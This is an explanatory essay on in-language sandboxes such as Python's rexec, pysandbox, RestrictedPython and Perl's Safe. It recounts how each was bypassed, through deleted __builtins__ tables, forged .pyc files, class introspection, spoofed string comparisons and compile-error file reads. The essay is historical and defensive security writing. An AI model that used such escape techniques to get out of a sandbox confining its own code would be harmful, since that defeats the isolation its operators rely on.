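# In-language sandboxes and how they were bypassed: Python rexec, Perl Safe, Java's SecurityManager, Node vm and Deno permissions

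## In-language sandboxes and what counts as a security boundary

An in-language sandbox confines untrusted code from inside the interpreter or runtime, the program that executes the code. It relies on rules in that program or its libraries, which might hide the function that opens files or reject certain instructions before the code runs. Since the mid-1990s, Python, Perl, Java and the JavaScript runtimes Node.js and Deno have all shipped features that developers used, or hoped to use, as sandboxes, and people have found ways around all of them. Python's maintainers withdrew theirs because it was unsafe. Java's maintainers retired theirs mainly because few people used it and it took a lot of work to maintain, while Perl and Deno still ship theirs.

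Many kinds of programs run code from strangers. In the 1990s, web browsers downloaded applets, small Java programs embedded in a page, and ran them on the visitor's machine. Editors and games load plugins written by outsiders. Some databases let users store functions written in a general-purpose language and run them inside the server, next to the data. Web products also let customers write scripts. Node Weekly's *The security concerns of a JavaScript sandbox with the Node.js VM module* describes a feature request in which a user wants to write JavaScript that runs within the platform and gives feedback, and cites the online coding service Replit as a real case.

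In each of these cases, the untrusted program is the guest code, or guest. The host is the trusted program that runs it and has access that the guest must not get. The browser is the host for the applet, and the database server is the host for the stored function. Running both in one process lets the guest call the host's functions directly and use the host's data without copying it, and nobody has to start and manage a second process. But the operating system grants access to a process as a whole and does not distinguish the host's code from the guest's within it.

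### Authority, and why guest code starts with so much of it

A sandbox tries to withhold authority, which *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines as the ability of a subject, such as a user or a running program, to access a resource. For a sandbox, the resources that matter are those outside the guest program, such as files, network connections and other processes. A bypass, or escape, is any way for guest code to gain authority that the sandbox was meant to deny.

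In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro use "permission" for what a program may do to the things it can access directly, and "authority" for all the effects it can cause, including those it causes through other programs. In their example, only Alice has permission to read a password file. If she sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file although he has no permission to open it. Similarly, a sandbox host might remove the guest's access to the file-opening function but leave it a logging function that writes to whatever path the caller supplies. The guest has lost a permission but can still write files. An audit that lists only what the guest may call directly will miss this remaining authority.

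Most of the authority in an ordinary program is ambient, meaning any code in the process can use it just by naming the resource. Miller, Yee and Shapiro compare this to a world of doors without keys, where a door opens by itself for anyone judged worthy. Their technical example is the Unix function that opens a file. The caller supplies a file name but no credentials, and whether the request succeeds depends on which user's account the program is running under.

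Two Unix commands show the alternative. When a user copies a file with `cp`, the shell passes `cp` the two file names as strings. `cp` has to open the files itself, and since the user could have named any file, it needs all of the user's authority over the file system to copy just one. If the user instead runs `cat` with its input and output redirected, the shell opens both files and passes them to `cat`, which could do the job with no other access. In practice, `cat` still runs with all the user's authority, as does nearly every other program on a desktop computer. Miller and Shapiro point out that a game of Solitaire can search its user's email and sell what it finds without breaking any rule of the operating system.

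Guest code inside a host process is in the same position as that Solitaire game. It starts out able to do everything the host can, and the sandbox has to take authority away from code that is already running inside the process.

### Neighbouring techniques

Memory safety is a different property, though sandboxes depend on it because guest code that could write to arbitrary memory could overwrite the sandbox's checks. A memory-safe language stops a program from reading or writing memory outside the objects it legitimately holds. This rules out a large class of bugs, but the program can still delete every file its user owns by calling the documented function for deleting files.

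A Python virtual environment gives a project its own directory of installed packages so that two projects can use different versions of a library. It doesn't confine code, which runs with the full authority of the user who started it.

Out-of-process isolation is the real alternative to an in-language sandbox. The guest runs in its own process, and the operating system or a hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) confines that whole process. An operating-system sandbox starts the process with reduced rights. The kernel, the core of the operating system that a process must go through to reach files and the network, refuses requests that exceed those rights. A container gives a group of processes their own view of the file system and network, but they share a kernel with the rest of the machine. A virtual machine runs a complete operating system, including its own kernel, on simulated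 hardware. In all these arrangements, the enforcing code sits outside the guest's process, in memory the guest cannot address, and works regardless of the guest's language.

### Boundaries and guard rails

Even out-of-process isolation is not always a security boundary. A security boundary is a separation that its maintainers promise to uphold against hostile code, so any way across it counts as a vulnerability. Some vendors publish that promise.

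Microsoft's *Security Servicing Criteria* for Windows, published in September 2018, describes a security boundary as a logical separation between the code and data of domains with different levels of trust. Microsoft intends to issue an update or guidance for a reported flaw if it violates the goal or intent of a security boundary or security feature and is severe enough to meet the bar for servicing. By default, other flaws are considered for a later version of Windows. The June 2018 draft worded the first condition more bluntly. According to The Register's *Microsoft reveals which Windows bugs it might decide not to fix* (2018), the flaw had to violate "a promise made by a security boundary" or by a feature that Microsoft had committed to defending.

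Microsoft's list for Windows has ten security boundaries, including those between processes, between virtual machines, and around applications in the AppContainer sandbox. Anything Microsoft has not named is not a boundary, and it identifies a few features that people commonly mistake for one, such as Windows Server Containers, which share a kernel. Microsoft does not intend these containers for tenants who may be hostile to each other and directs such users to containers that run inside a virtual machine. Whether a container provides a security boundary therefore depends largely on its type.

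Microsoft classes another group of Windows features as defence in depth, meaning that they make attacks harder but are not security boundaries. Address space layout randomisation, for instance, scatters a program's contents around memory so that an attacker cannot predict where they are. By default, Microsoft does not issue a fix when one of these features is bypassed, reasoning that the attacker still needs to exploit a flaw in an actual boundary or trick the user to do harm. It takes a similar approach to the prompt that asks a Windows administrator to approve a change. Microsoft's *Definition of a Security Vulnerability* does not count a bypass of this prompt as a vulnerability, because the prompt is not a security boundary.

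Language projects also decide which of their mechanisms count as security boundaries, and their decisions differ. Perl's security team does not handle escapes from Safe, the module that runs code in a restricted compartment, as security issues, and it refers anyone with untrusted code to an operating-system sandbox. Node.js' *VM (executing JavaScript)* warns developers not to run untrusted code with the vm module. Deno's *nodes security problem*, by contrast, advertises Deno's permission system as a way to run untrusted code "with confidence". What a project promises determines who has to act when someone finds a hole, which in Safe's case is whoever chose to rely on it. The promise does not measure how strong the mechanism is, since a boundary can have holes and a feature without any promise may go unbroken for years because nobody has tried to attack it.

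A mechanism without such a promise may still be useful for preventing accidents. Node.js has another such mechanism besides the vm module, a permission model that can, for example, let a process read files but not write them. According to the documentation, which compares the model to a seat belt, it keeps trusted code from changing files or using resources by mistake, but malicious code can bypass it. Node.js' *Security* likewise classes all code that Node.js is asked to run as trusted, including every package that a developer installs from the public npm registry, so a malicious package does not count as a vulnerability in Node.js. Data arriving over the network is untrusted, and a flaw in Node.js that let such data run arbitrary code in a correctly written application would count as a vulnerability.

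The seat-belt comparison works because faulty code and malicious code meet a check in different ways. A faulty program tries to write to the wrong directory because somebody got a path wrong, and it does so through the usual function, which the sandbox checks. Its mistakes are unrelated to the gaps in the sandbox. The author of a malicious program can read the sandbox's source code, look for the one function the designers forgot, and use only that. A check that covers nearly every route is therefore very good protection against accidents but may be almost none against an attacker. An attacker who finds a bug in a well-meant program may also be able to control it with crafted input, so whether a guard rail is enough depends on the guest program's inputs as well as its author.

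### What a reference monitor requires

The distinction between accident and malice predates all of these languages. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report to the US Air Force, Anderson (1972) examined how users with different security clearances might share one computer when some of them could write and run their own programs. He found that the designers of commercial systems had considered only a benign environment, in which apparent violations were presumably accidents, and that the existing controls were there to contain errors. He also thought there was little chance of making such a system secure later unless security had been designed into it from the start.

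Anderson's solution was the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. He set three conditions for it, and each requires something specific of a language runtime.

The mechanism must be tamper-proof, since a check that the guest can alter protects nothing. Hardware and kernels get much of this from memory protection. An in-language sandbox shares its memory with the guest, so the runtime has to keep the guest away from the checking code and everything that code relies on. This is hard in languages where programs can redefine standard functions while running, or use introspection to examine their own classes, functions and call frames. A check written in the same language as the guest is one more object that the guest may be able to reach.

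It must also always be invoked. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed the same requirement in 1975 under its now usual name, complete mediation, which Wikipedia's article *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* describes as checking every access to every object for authority. For a runtime, "every access" includes access through file functions, the import system, debugging tools, extension modules written in C, and any library routine that opens a file while doing something else. Anderson added that if the check is suspended for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standards. In a language, those programs can include much of the standard library.

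Finally, the mechanism must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it meets the first two requirements. Anderson did not trust attack exercises as a substitute, because every team known to have tried to break into a system had succeeded, and a failed attempt would have left the system's security unknown. For a runtime, this means the designers must separate the part that enforces the rules from the rest of the interpreter, which is usually large and changes with every release.

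Anderson's example shows how a system can fail all three requirements. On the Honeywell HIS 635 computer, a hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs had to call the operating system, GCOS III, for input and output, and most of GCOS III ran with that confinement suspended, so the check was not always invoked. GCOS III could not serve as the reference monitor either, because it and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Penetration exercises against it had also succeeded, so it was not tamper-proof. An interpreter whose library functions act for guest code with the whole process's authority has much the same structure.

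He did think a programmed interpreter might serve as the reference monitor of a query system, whose users can only ask questions of a database, but that general-purpose systems would need the checks in hardware. His reason was efficiency on the machines of 1972, so the remark does not show that software checks must fail. His condition that users of a secure query system have no means of doing general programming is more relevant here, because in-language sandboxes give the guest a general programming language. The designers of these sandboxes have put the check in very different places.

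| Mechanism | Introduced | Where the check sits | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python's rexec | Mid-1990s | In the set of names and modules the guest can reach | Out of service since Python 2.3 (2003) |
| Perl's Safe | Mid-1990s | In the compiler, which rejects forbidden operations | Still ships, without support as a security mechanism |
| Java's SecurityManager | 1996 | In sensitive library calls, which examine their callers | Out of service since Java 24 (2025) |
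| Node's vm module | 2010 | No access check; the guest gets a separate global object | Still ships, with a warning against untrusted code |
| Deno's permission flags | 2018 | In the runtime's operations on files, network and the like, for the whole program | Still ships; Deno advertises it for untrusted code |

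## Hiding dangerous names: Python's rexec and its successors

Python's restricted execution framework tried to confine guest code by controlling the names it could use. A Python program typically opens a file by calling the function `open` and reaches the network by importing the module `socket`. If every name available to the guest leads to something harmless, the guest should be able to run in the host's interpreter without gaining the host's privileges.

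The Python documentation's *Restricted Execution* chapter describes the host as a supervisor that builds a "padded cell" and runs the guest inside it. The guest sees functions with familiar names, but the supervisor decides what they do. The chapter states that untrusted code "cannot break out of its cell", but it uses the term "restricted execution" rather than "safe-Python" because true safety is hard to define and depends on how the supervisor builds the cell.

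### Building the padded cell

The `rexec` module restricted a guest's code by changing the built-in functions it could call. When Python meets a name that a program has not defined, it looks in a table called `__builtins__`, which holds the functions available everywhere, such as `len` and `open`. A host created an `RExec` object and passed the guest's code to its `r_exec` method, which ran the code with a different table. According to the Python documentation's *rexec* page, this table left out the standard versions of `open`, `reload` (which loads a module again) and `__import__` (which carries out the `import` statement). RExec put its own methods in their place, so a guest that called `open` was actually calling `r_open`, which the host could rewrite.

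RExec used a list of allowed modules. The guest could import eighteen of the modules built into the interpreter, such as those for mathematics, checksums and audio data. It also received cut-down copies of two more powerful modules. Its `os` module kept fifteen names, enough to list a directory but not to delete a file or start a program, and its `sys` module kept seven. A comment in the source code, reproduced in PyXR's *rexec.py*, calls these copies "fake" modules.

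Because rexec listed the modules it allowed but the built-in functions it forbade, a guest could call a dangerous function that the maintainers had overlooked but could not import a dangerous module they had overlooked. They listed only the forbidden functions because most built-in functions are harmless, and they promised to add new dangerous ones as Python acquired them. Guido van Rossum, Python's creator, described this approach as a convenience. The default policy also let the guest read any file through `r_open`, but not write to files.

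The interpreter added a second layer of protection. If a piece of code used a `__builtins__` table other than the standard one, the interpreter ran it in restricted mode, which blocked access to some attributes (the named parts of an object). These included `func_globals`, which leads from a function to all the names in the module that defines it, and `__dict__`, the table of a class's or an object's contents.

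Hosts often need to give the guest an object of their own, such as a document to edit. The `Bastion` module wrapped the object so that a filter function checked the name of each attribute before the guest could use it. According to the Python documentation's *Bastion* page, the filter by default refused names that began with an underscore, which Python programmers use for internal parts. The wrapper held a function that could reach the original object, so it needed restricted mode to protect that function's internals, and according to the documentation, hosts should always use Bastion with rexec.

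The early warnings were about lesser dangers. A guest could end the whole program by calling `sys.exit`, so hosts had to catch the exception it raised. A guest could also exhaust memory or processor time, as the Python 2.1 documentation notes near the top of its rexec page. Later editions add a warning there about "known vulnerabilities".

### Letting the guest write to one directory

The documentation's example shows how hard it is to loosen such a policy safely. A host wants to let the guest write files in `/tmp`, the Unix directory for temporary files, so it replaces `r_open` with a version that first checks that the file name begins with `/tmp/`. That check alone is easy to bypass, because two dots in a path mean the directory above. The name `/tmp/../etc/passwd` passes the check but refers to the system's list of users. The replacement therefore also rejects names with a two-dot step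 in the middle or at the end. It checks for names that begin with two dots too, but this is redundant because the first check has already rejected them.

This check is too strict because it refuses `/tmp/foo/../bar`, which normally means `/tmp/bar`, a file the guest may write. To accept it, the host would have to simplify the path before checking it. The documentation advised against this because simple code that is sometimes overly restrictive may be preferable to complex code that hides a security hole. But even the strict check examines only the text of the path. If another program has left a symbolic link (a file that redirects to another path) in `/tmp` that points outside the directory, the operating system will follow it after the check has passed.

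In *rexec* (March 2002), Armin Rigo reported a hole that a better path check would not have closed. Python can store a compiled copy of a module in a `.pyc` file to avoid translating the source each time. Rigo's guest code wrote a forged compiled file into a directory it had permission to use, then imported it. The forged instructions returned the caller's frame, the interpreter's record of a function call in progress, including the names available to it. Through that frame, the guest code could reach the original, unrestricted built-ins.

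Van Rossum pointed out that RExec blocked file writes by default, so only hosts that had relaxed this rule were exposed. But he also saw that a guest could change its own module search path, so any writable directory was enough for the attack. Rigo added that even a host that allowed no writes could be at risk, because another guest, or someone uploading files by FTP, might already have put the forged file in place.

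Van Rossum rejected checking compiled instructions as they ran because it would slow Python considerably, and Python had no verifier like Java's to check them beforehand. Rigo's patch instead made RExec ignore compiled files by default. In his attack, the guest wrote only where the host allowed it to, so the file check worked as intended. The guest escaped because the import system trusted its file as if Python's compiler had produced it.

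### From a value to its class, and onward

When a name is deleted from the guest's table, the object it referred to stays in memory because the host and the interpreter still use it. Python's introspection features give guest code many ways to reach that object without its name.

A guest can start from any value, even an empty string:

1. The value's `__class__` attribute leads to its class, the type it belongs to.
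2. That class leads to the classes it builds on. For the kind of class that Python 2.2 introduced, the chain always ends at a class named `object`.
3. `object` has a method, `__subclasses__`, that returns the classes built directly on it. By repeating the call on each of these, the guest can find nearly every such class loaded in the process.
4. In Python 2, one of them was the type of open files. Creating an instance of that type opened a file, with no need for a function named `open`.

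A sandbox can block the file type, but guest code may still reach files through functions. A Python function keeps a reference to the names of the module that defined it, because it needs them to run. If the host passes the guest a harmless function that formats dates, and the guest can read its `func_globals`, the guest obtains the module's names and, through them, the real `open`. Van Rossum thought this was the real difficulty, because "harmful access may be granted via innocent-looking access".

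A guest that gets hold of a frame can also follow the chain of calls back to the host's code, because each frame points to the frame of the function that called it. Python exposes frames through tracebacks, the records it creates when an error occurs, and through generators, which are functions that can pause and resume.

Restricted mode blocked these routes by hiding one attribute after another. This works only if the list of attributes is complete, and any new kind of object added to the language can make it incomplete. In a discussion started by van Rossum (2009), the Python developer Martin v. Löwis said the existing set looked arbitrary and wished somebody would present a design explaining which attributes needed restricting and why.

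### How rexec came to an end

On 4 July, Eric Jacobs (2002) published the report that did most to discredit rexec that year, *del __builtins__ breaks out of rexec*. It showed that a guest could remove every restriction, without any of this navigation, by deleting its own `__builtins__` table. The next time the host ran code in the same cell, Python replaced the missing table with the calling code's table, which was the host's unrestricted one. The interpreter used the same table to determine whether code was in restricted mode, so the second layer disappeared too. The reference monitor was therefore not tamper-proof, and Jacobs called it a design error to implement restrictions with an object that the restricted code could modify.

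The report attracted little notice until 24 August, when Troels Therkelsen described the same behaviour on a public newsgroup. Samuele Pedroni forwarded the message to Python's developers in *Security hole in rexec?* (2002). In Therkelsen's demonstration, the guest first tried to access the host's output stream and received an error. It then deleted the table, tried again and got the stream. Pedroni also found the hole in Python 1.5.2, a version from 1999. This suggested to him that few people were using rexec or testing it hard.

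In *Security hole in rexec?*, van Rossum (2002) answered that his recommendation was "the same as always: don't trust rexec". A correspondent objected that the project was advertising rexec to the public as safe while telling its own developers otherwise. The correspondent drafted a documentation warning against relying on rexec for "production ready" security, with a suggestion to use separate processes instead. Van Rossum accepted it on 27 August. In September, he also applied Jacobs's fix, but repeated that nobody should consider rexec safe.

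By then Python 2.2, released in December 2001, had brought a larger problem. It began to merge the classes that programmers write with the types built into the interpreter, which Python had kept separate. According to Python's guide to the change, programmers could now build their own versions of built-in types such as dictionaries and lists. The new kind of class, called new-style, existed alongside the old "classic" kind.

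On 14 December 2002, in *known obvious thing or bug (rexec)?*, Pedroni compared classic and new-style classes in restricted mode. Python refused to let him change an attribute of a classic class he had defined, because that mode makes such classes read-only, but it allowed the same change to a new-style class. Van Rossum asked whether this let untrusted code escape the sandbox. Pedroni answered that new-style classes lacked basically all the checks that Python's developers had written for classic ones.

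A writable class is dangerous because the host may use it too. If the guest can replace a method on a class the host passed in, the host will run the guest's version the next time it calls that method. Jeremy Hylton's *rexec.py unuseable* (2003) identified a related route through descriptors, objects that run their own code when a program reads or sets an attribute. A guest could use descriptors to make the trusted interpreter run the guest's code without restriction.

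One developer wanted to keep the scheme, arguing that the problems so far had come from changes to the language and would become rarer as Python matured. Van Rossum (2002), in *known obvious thing or bug (rexec)?*, did not believe Python's core would ever change slowly enough for developers to fix security holes faster than new code created them. He pointed out that holes were still being found in Java, which had received far more scrutiny, and suggested a separate "secure Python" project. The developer answered that changes as large as the class merger would be rare, and van Rossum replied that "Every change is a potential security hole."

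The history supports van Rossum's conclusion, but language change explains only part of it. New-style classes fit his account, since their designers added a major feature without extending the checks to it. The deleted-table hole doesn't fit, because it came from rexec's own design and was already present in 1.5.2, so freezing the language would not have removed it on its own.

On 6 January 2003, van Rossum disabled both rexec and Bastion. His message for the rexec change, recorded in *python/dist/src/Lib rexec.py,1.46,1.47* (2003), was "Sabotage rexec.py. It is not safe since the new-style classes." He added a line that raised an error whenever a program tried to create an RExec object, then added the same line to Bastion, as *python/dist/src/Lib Bastion.py,1.6,1.7* (2003) shows. He kept the files, explaining in *Bastion too* (2003) that he did not want to lose their revision history if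 someone "miraculously" fixed all the holes.

His public notice, *Deleting rexec.py and Bastion.py* (2003), told users to immediately stop relying on either module to guard against anonymously submitted code. The project did not have the resources to repair them. He wrote that older versions also had known holes, but that those in Python 2.2 were big enough to "drive an airplane carrier through". The next day he also disabled the modules in the maintenance branch for Python 2.2, which left PostgreSQL's PL/Python, a language for functions stored in the database, without the sandbox it had relied on. Python 3 later dropped both modules.

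### Safelite and the second attempt

In February 2009, a developer known as tav proposed reviving restricted mode. He wanted to let users of his application run their own code on App Engine, Google's hosting service. App Engine already sandboxed the whole application, and restricted mode would add another barrier inside that sandbox.

Tav blamed rexec's failure on its reliance on classes. His alternative passed functions to the guest and kept their private data in closures, the variables a function retains from where it was defined. The guest could call these functions but was not supposed to be able to read the data. Ivan Krstić, who took part in the van Rossum discussion, illustrated the idea with a function that held a password and returned only a scrambled version of it. In ordinary Python, the guest could read the password from the closure. With tav's protections, the attempt produced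 an error.

Tav believed that restricted mode was nearly sufficient and that a six-line patch would close the remaining gaps, `__subclasses__` and generator frames. Benjamin Peterson doubted that the developers should commit to maintaining such guards as the language grew. Pedroni raised a separate problem with trusted code that receives objects from the guest. He warned that Python gives an object many ways to misrepresent its type, and that a guest's object might even redefine what counts as equal to it.

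To convince the sceptics, tav published a small sandbox, `safelite.py`, on 23 February 2009 and challenged people to break it. (Victor Stinner, who later built on it, dates it to 2010.) Safelite gave players a function for reading files, and they had to find a way to write a file (van Rossum, 2009, in *Challenge*).

Safelite was broken the same day, in the way Pedroni had described. *Challenge* (Holden, 2009) quotes a message from van Rossum showing the solution he and Ian Bicking worked out together. Before opening a file, Safelite checked that the requested mode was equal to `'r'`, for reading. Their solution supplied a custom string that contained `'w'`, for writing, but was defined to compare as equal to `'r'`. The check therefore passed, and the underlying function used the string's real contents. Rexec's `/tmp` example also tests the mode by comparison, so it appears to have had the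 same weakness from Python 2.2 onwards, when programmers could first define their own string types.

Another player, Farshid, replaced the built-in function `isinstance`, which tests an object's type. Safelite's trusted code called `isinstance` on the file object it was trying to hide, which passed that object to Farshid's replacement. Farshid could then use it to make a new file object. Van Rossum concluded that tav would have to stop sharing built-ins between the supervisor and the guest. Tav (2009), in *Challenge*, concluded more broadly that safe code should never assume anything about the state of global names. Steve Holden was reminded of the old restricted module, which had died a "death of 1,000 cuts".

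### Three years of pysandbox

Stinner, a Python core developer, thought tav had found something worth pursuing and released his own sandbox, pysandbox, in June 2010. According to *The pysandbox project is broken* (Coghlan, 2013), Stinner began it to prove wrong the colleagues who had told him it would not work, and he hoped to add it to Python once it was stable. Stinner explained in *Python jails* (2011) that pysandbox used a list of permitted built-in functions but a list of forbidden attributes. He tested it publicly on a French Python channel, using a chat bot that ran whatever code people sent it. Most users were trying to break out of the sandbox.

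Stinner (2013) reports in *The pysandbox project is broken* that someone escaped the sandbox three months after its release by modifying the `__builtins__` table, which had also been central to rexec's problems eight years earlier. Stinner wanted to replace the table with a protected type, but CPython, the standard implementation of Python, required an ordinary dictionary, so he blocked the common ways of changing a dictionary instead. Another attacker then found that a dictionary's initialisation method could also change it, and Stinner blocked that too. More vulnerabilities followed seven months later.

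In late 2013, participants in a security contest targeting pysandbox found two holes in less than a day. One let sandboxed code read files without opening them itself. Python's `compile` function turns source text into runnable code, and the caller also tells it which file the text supposedly came from. If the text contains a syntax error, Python looks up the faulty line in the named file and includes it in the error message. Sandboxed code could therefore submit text with a deliberate syntax error, name any file on the disk, and read that file one line at a time through the error messages.

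The second hole used a context manager, an object with a method that Python calls when a block of code ends. If the block ends in an error, Python passes the method a traceback. The guest followed the traceback to a frame, went back through the callers to the host's code and read its global names.

Stinner fixed both holes but gave up on the design. He regarded the `compile` hole as proof that nobody could put a sandbox inside CPython, because blocking `open` and the file type was not enough if unrelated functions could read files indirectly. One example cannot prove such a general claim, but it does show that functions not meant for opening files can still access them, and that an auditor can find these functions only by knowing what every function does internally. For Stinner, this meant trusting the whole interpreter, which had more than 126,000 lines of C in just two directories of the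 Python 3.4 source code.

Stinner also objected that the protections had made pysandbox useless for anything much more complex than evaluating `1+(2*3)`, a problem that would have remained even if the holes had stopped appearing. Ordinary operations were unavailable. He gave the statement for deleting a dictionary entry as an example, although his notes in *pysandbox* list it as permitted, so the rule may have varied between versions. The host could not pass arbitrary objects into the sandbox, and users could not turn off an individual protection that got in their way, because the sandbox needed all of them.

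Other developers faced the same dilemma. In 2014, a developer writing a game replied to the 2009 discussion with a stricter sandbox based on tav's, which he said had withstood every published exploit he could find. Stinner found that it blocked almost everything, including modules that even a simple chat bot would need. He warned that each module the developer allowed might open a new hole. Chris Angelico, who had failed at a sandbox of his own, thought that anyone who started with all of Python and cut out the dangerous parts was "doomed to miss something", and that starting from nothing and adding features would be a gigantic job before the result was worth calling a language.

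Several companies had contacted Stinner about using pysandbox in production, and the demand has persisted. Merrill explains in *Smoltalk* that Hugging Face's smolagents, a framework for AI agents, runs generated Python in a local interpreter. Stinner advised putting the whole Python process in an external sandbox. PyPy, an alternative implementation of Python, offered a version of this, in which guest code runs in a subprocess that cannot perform input or output itself. The subprocess sends each request through a pipe to a trusted outer process, which decides whether to carry it out.

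The guide *Python Security* likewise tells readers not to build a sandbox inside CPython. It mentions that naming a Unicode character, such as the snowman, in a string literal makes Python import a module, so a guest can trigger an import without writing an `import` statement or calling a function.

### Watching events and rewriting source

Python has since added audit hooks, a feature that resembles a sandbox check. The design document PEP 578 introduced them. A host can register a function that the interpreter calls on certain events, such as an import or the start of a shell command. Audit hooks are a monitoring tool, but a hook can stop the operation by raising an error.

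The CTF Team at the University of British Columbia (2024) encountered a hook used this way in a hacking contest. The team called this an "unintended usage" and found it surprisingly effective. The hook blocked shell commands and prevented the team from constructing compiled code by hand, but it detected only operations that Python reported as events. Importing an already loaded module produced no event, and the hook also missed some potentially dangerous library functions. Unlike rexec's lists, though, it applies to an operation regardless of which name the guest used to reach it.

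RestrictedPython, which grew out of the Zope web application server, limits the guest to a subset of Python. It processes the guest's source code before Python runs it, rejecting some constructs and rewriting others so that an operation such as reading an attribute becomes a call to a checking function that the host controls. When Stinner abandoned pysandbox, a participant in *The pysandbox project is broken* suggested that a limited and well-defined subset might work, and cited Zope's long experience.

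In 2016, another programmer invited attacks on a new sandbox, which led to a dispute over whether Stinner's argument about the size of the interpreter applies to a subset of Python. Stinner objected that giving a guest access to strings alone exposed about 20,000 lines of C code. Steven D'Aprano (2016), in *Challenge*, replied that the guest could call 44 string methods, not arbitrary lines of C, and that an auditor just had to establish what each method returned. If a method returned only true or false, he argued, its internal code did not matter.

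D'Aprano was right that the number of lines exaggerates what a guest can reach. But Stinner had found within minutes that the string formatting method can read an object's attributes, so it may return an ordinary string containing information the guest should not have. D'Aprano also conceded one exception to his argument, a bug in the C code that might crash the program or let an attacker run arbitrary code.

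RestrictedPython ran into a bug of that general kind. OSV's *CVE-2025-22153* (2025) describes a type confusion error, in which the interpreter treats one kind of object as another, in CPython versions from 3.11 up to but not including 3.13.2. The error occurred in a form of error handling written `except*`, and guest code could use it to bypass RestrictedPython from version 6.0 until version 8.0. The maintainers wrote in GCVE's *GHSA-gmj9-h825-chq2* (2025) that the repair belonged in Python itself, and they removed `except*` from the language they accepted until that repair was complete. RestrictedPython examines the source before Python runs it, so rejecting this syntax could keep guests away from the faulty code.

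## Forbidding operations at compile time: Perl's Safe

Perl's Safe module restricts the operations in guest code, whereas rexec restricted the names it could use. Before Perl runs a program, it compiles the source text into operators (also called opcodes), small steps such as adding two numbers or opening a file. Safe gives the compiler a list of forbidden operators, and the compiler rejects any guest code that contains one. Python guest code could recover the file-opening function from an object that still referred to it, but Perl guest code can't open a file itself unless its compiled form contains the `open` operator, whatever names it uses.

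Malcolm Beattie designed Safe, which first shipped with Perl 5.002. Tim Bunce later reworked it to use a separate module, Opcode, for the operator lists. In *New Safe.pm fixes security hole*, Garcia-Suarez (2010) describes Safe as "an experiment to bring compile-time safety to perl".

### The namespace and the operator mask

The host creates a compartment, an object that holds the restrictions, and passes guest code to its `reval` method as a string. According to the documentation for Perl's *Safe*, each compartment has its own namespace and operator mask.

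Perl keeps global variables and functions in packages, and the outermost package is `main`. While guest code runs, Safe makes a different package look like `main`. If the guest sets `$main::debug`, it changes a variable in its own package, not the host's. Garcia-Suarez compares this to `chroot`, a Unix call that makes one directory look like the top of the file system.

The operator mask is a string of bits, one for each operator, that marks which operators are forbidden. Perl 5.8.0 had about 350 operators, so its masks were 44 bytes long. Perl checks the mask while it compiles the guest's code, but not when the resulting operators run.

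The mask would be of little use without the namespace. Perl compiled the host's own functions without a mask, so they may contain any operator. A guest that could name those functions could call one that opens files or starts programs.

Suppose a host shares a variable `$price`, which holds 50, and runs two snippets in a new compartment. The first is permitted:

```perl
$price * 1.2
```

The second is not, because `system` starts another program:

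```perl
$price = 0; system("ls");
```

In both cases, `reval` wraps the text in a small subroutine and passes that subroutine to a function in Opcode, along with the compartment's package and mask. The function applies the restrictions and calls the subroutine, which compiles the text. The first snippet uses operators that fetch a variable, load a constant and multiply. The default mask allows all of them, so Perl runs the code and `reval` returns 60.

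The compiler stops when it reaches `system` in the second snippet. It records in `$@`, Perl's variable for error messages, that the operation mask trapped the operator. The assignment to `$price` comes first and is permitted, but Perl compiles the whole snippet before running any of it, so `$price` is still 50.

A guest might try to hide `system` in a string and compile that string later with Perl's `eval`. The default mask forbids this use of `eval`. If a host allows it, the mask still applies while the guest runs, so Perl rejects the hidden code when the guest tries to compile it. According to the documentation, the only danger here is a lesser one, that a guest could use such attempts to find out which operations the host permits.

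### Which operators to allow

A new compartment forbids every operator outside a default set. If Perl's developers add an operator and forget to classify it, guest code cannot use it. This is safer than rexec's list of forbidden built-in functions. A host can add or remove single operators or the named groups listed in Perl's *Opcode* documentation.

| Group | Examples of its operators | In the default set |
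|---|---|---|
| `:base_core` | Arithmetic, comparison, pattern matching, subroutine calls | Yes |
| `:base_mem` | Joining and repeating strings | Yes |
| `:base_loop` | Loops, `map`, `grep` | Yes |
| `:base_orig` | Creating objects, formatting text, pipes | Yes |
| `:base_io` | Reading and writing through open file handles | Not since Opcode 1.07 |
| `:filesys_open` | Opening and closing files | No |
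| `:subprocess` | Starting other programs | No |
| `:still_to_be_decided` | Network sockets, sorting, `eval` of a string | No |
| `:dangerous` | Direct system calls | No |

Somebody still has to know what each operator can do, and some of the judgements in the list are uncertain. Its authors call `:base_orig` a "hotchpotch" of operators still waiting for consideration, yet the default set includes it. One of these operators is `bless`, which turns a piece of data into an object and is listed with a warning that a guest could use it to change the ownership of objects. Sorting is outside the default set because of "assorted problems including core dumps", meaning it could crash the interpreter. The operator that expands file name patterns belongs to `:subprocess` because it can give access to a shell.

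The reasoning behind the input and output group appears in Beattie's early documentation, which MetaCPAN's *Safe* page preserves. The original mask forbade `open` but allowed `print` and `sysread`, because a guest could read or write only through a file handle, and it could have a handle only if the host had put one in the compartment. The current Opcode documentation repeats this reasoning but adds an exception for "the magical open of ARGV". When a Perl program reads from the special handle `ARGV`, Perl itself opens the files named in the program's argument list, so an operator for reading can also open a file, much as Python's `compile` function could read one while preparing an error message.

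The Opcode documentation advises anyone who cares about safety not to rely on the definition of any operator group, including the default, because the definitions may change. The developers of each host program must therefore review several hundred operators themselves.

### What the guest shares with the host

A compartment cannot be completely separate from the program around it. Many Perl functions work on the variable `$_` when the caller gives no argument, and subroutines receive their arguments in the array `@_`, so Safe shares both. It also shares a few dozen internal functions, including some that pattern matching needs for Unicode text. Safe individually lists the functions it shares from the `UNIVERSAL` package, whose methods every Perl object inherits. According to a comment in Safe's source code, sharing the whole package would let guest code take over the functions in it.

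A host can share more variables and functions by name. For example, it can give a guest limited access to files by sharing a function that checks a requested path before opening the file. The guest can call this function even though the mask forbids `open`, because Perl compiled the function outside the compartment. As with the `/tmp` check in rexec's documentation, the path check must withstand hostile arguments.

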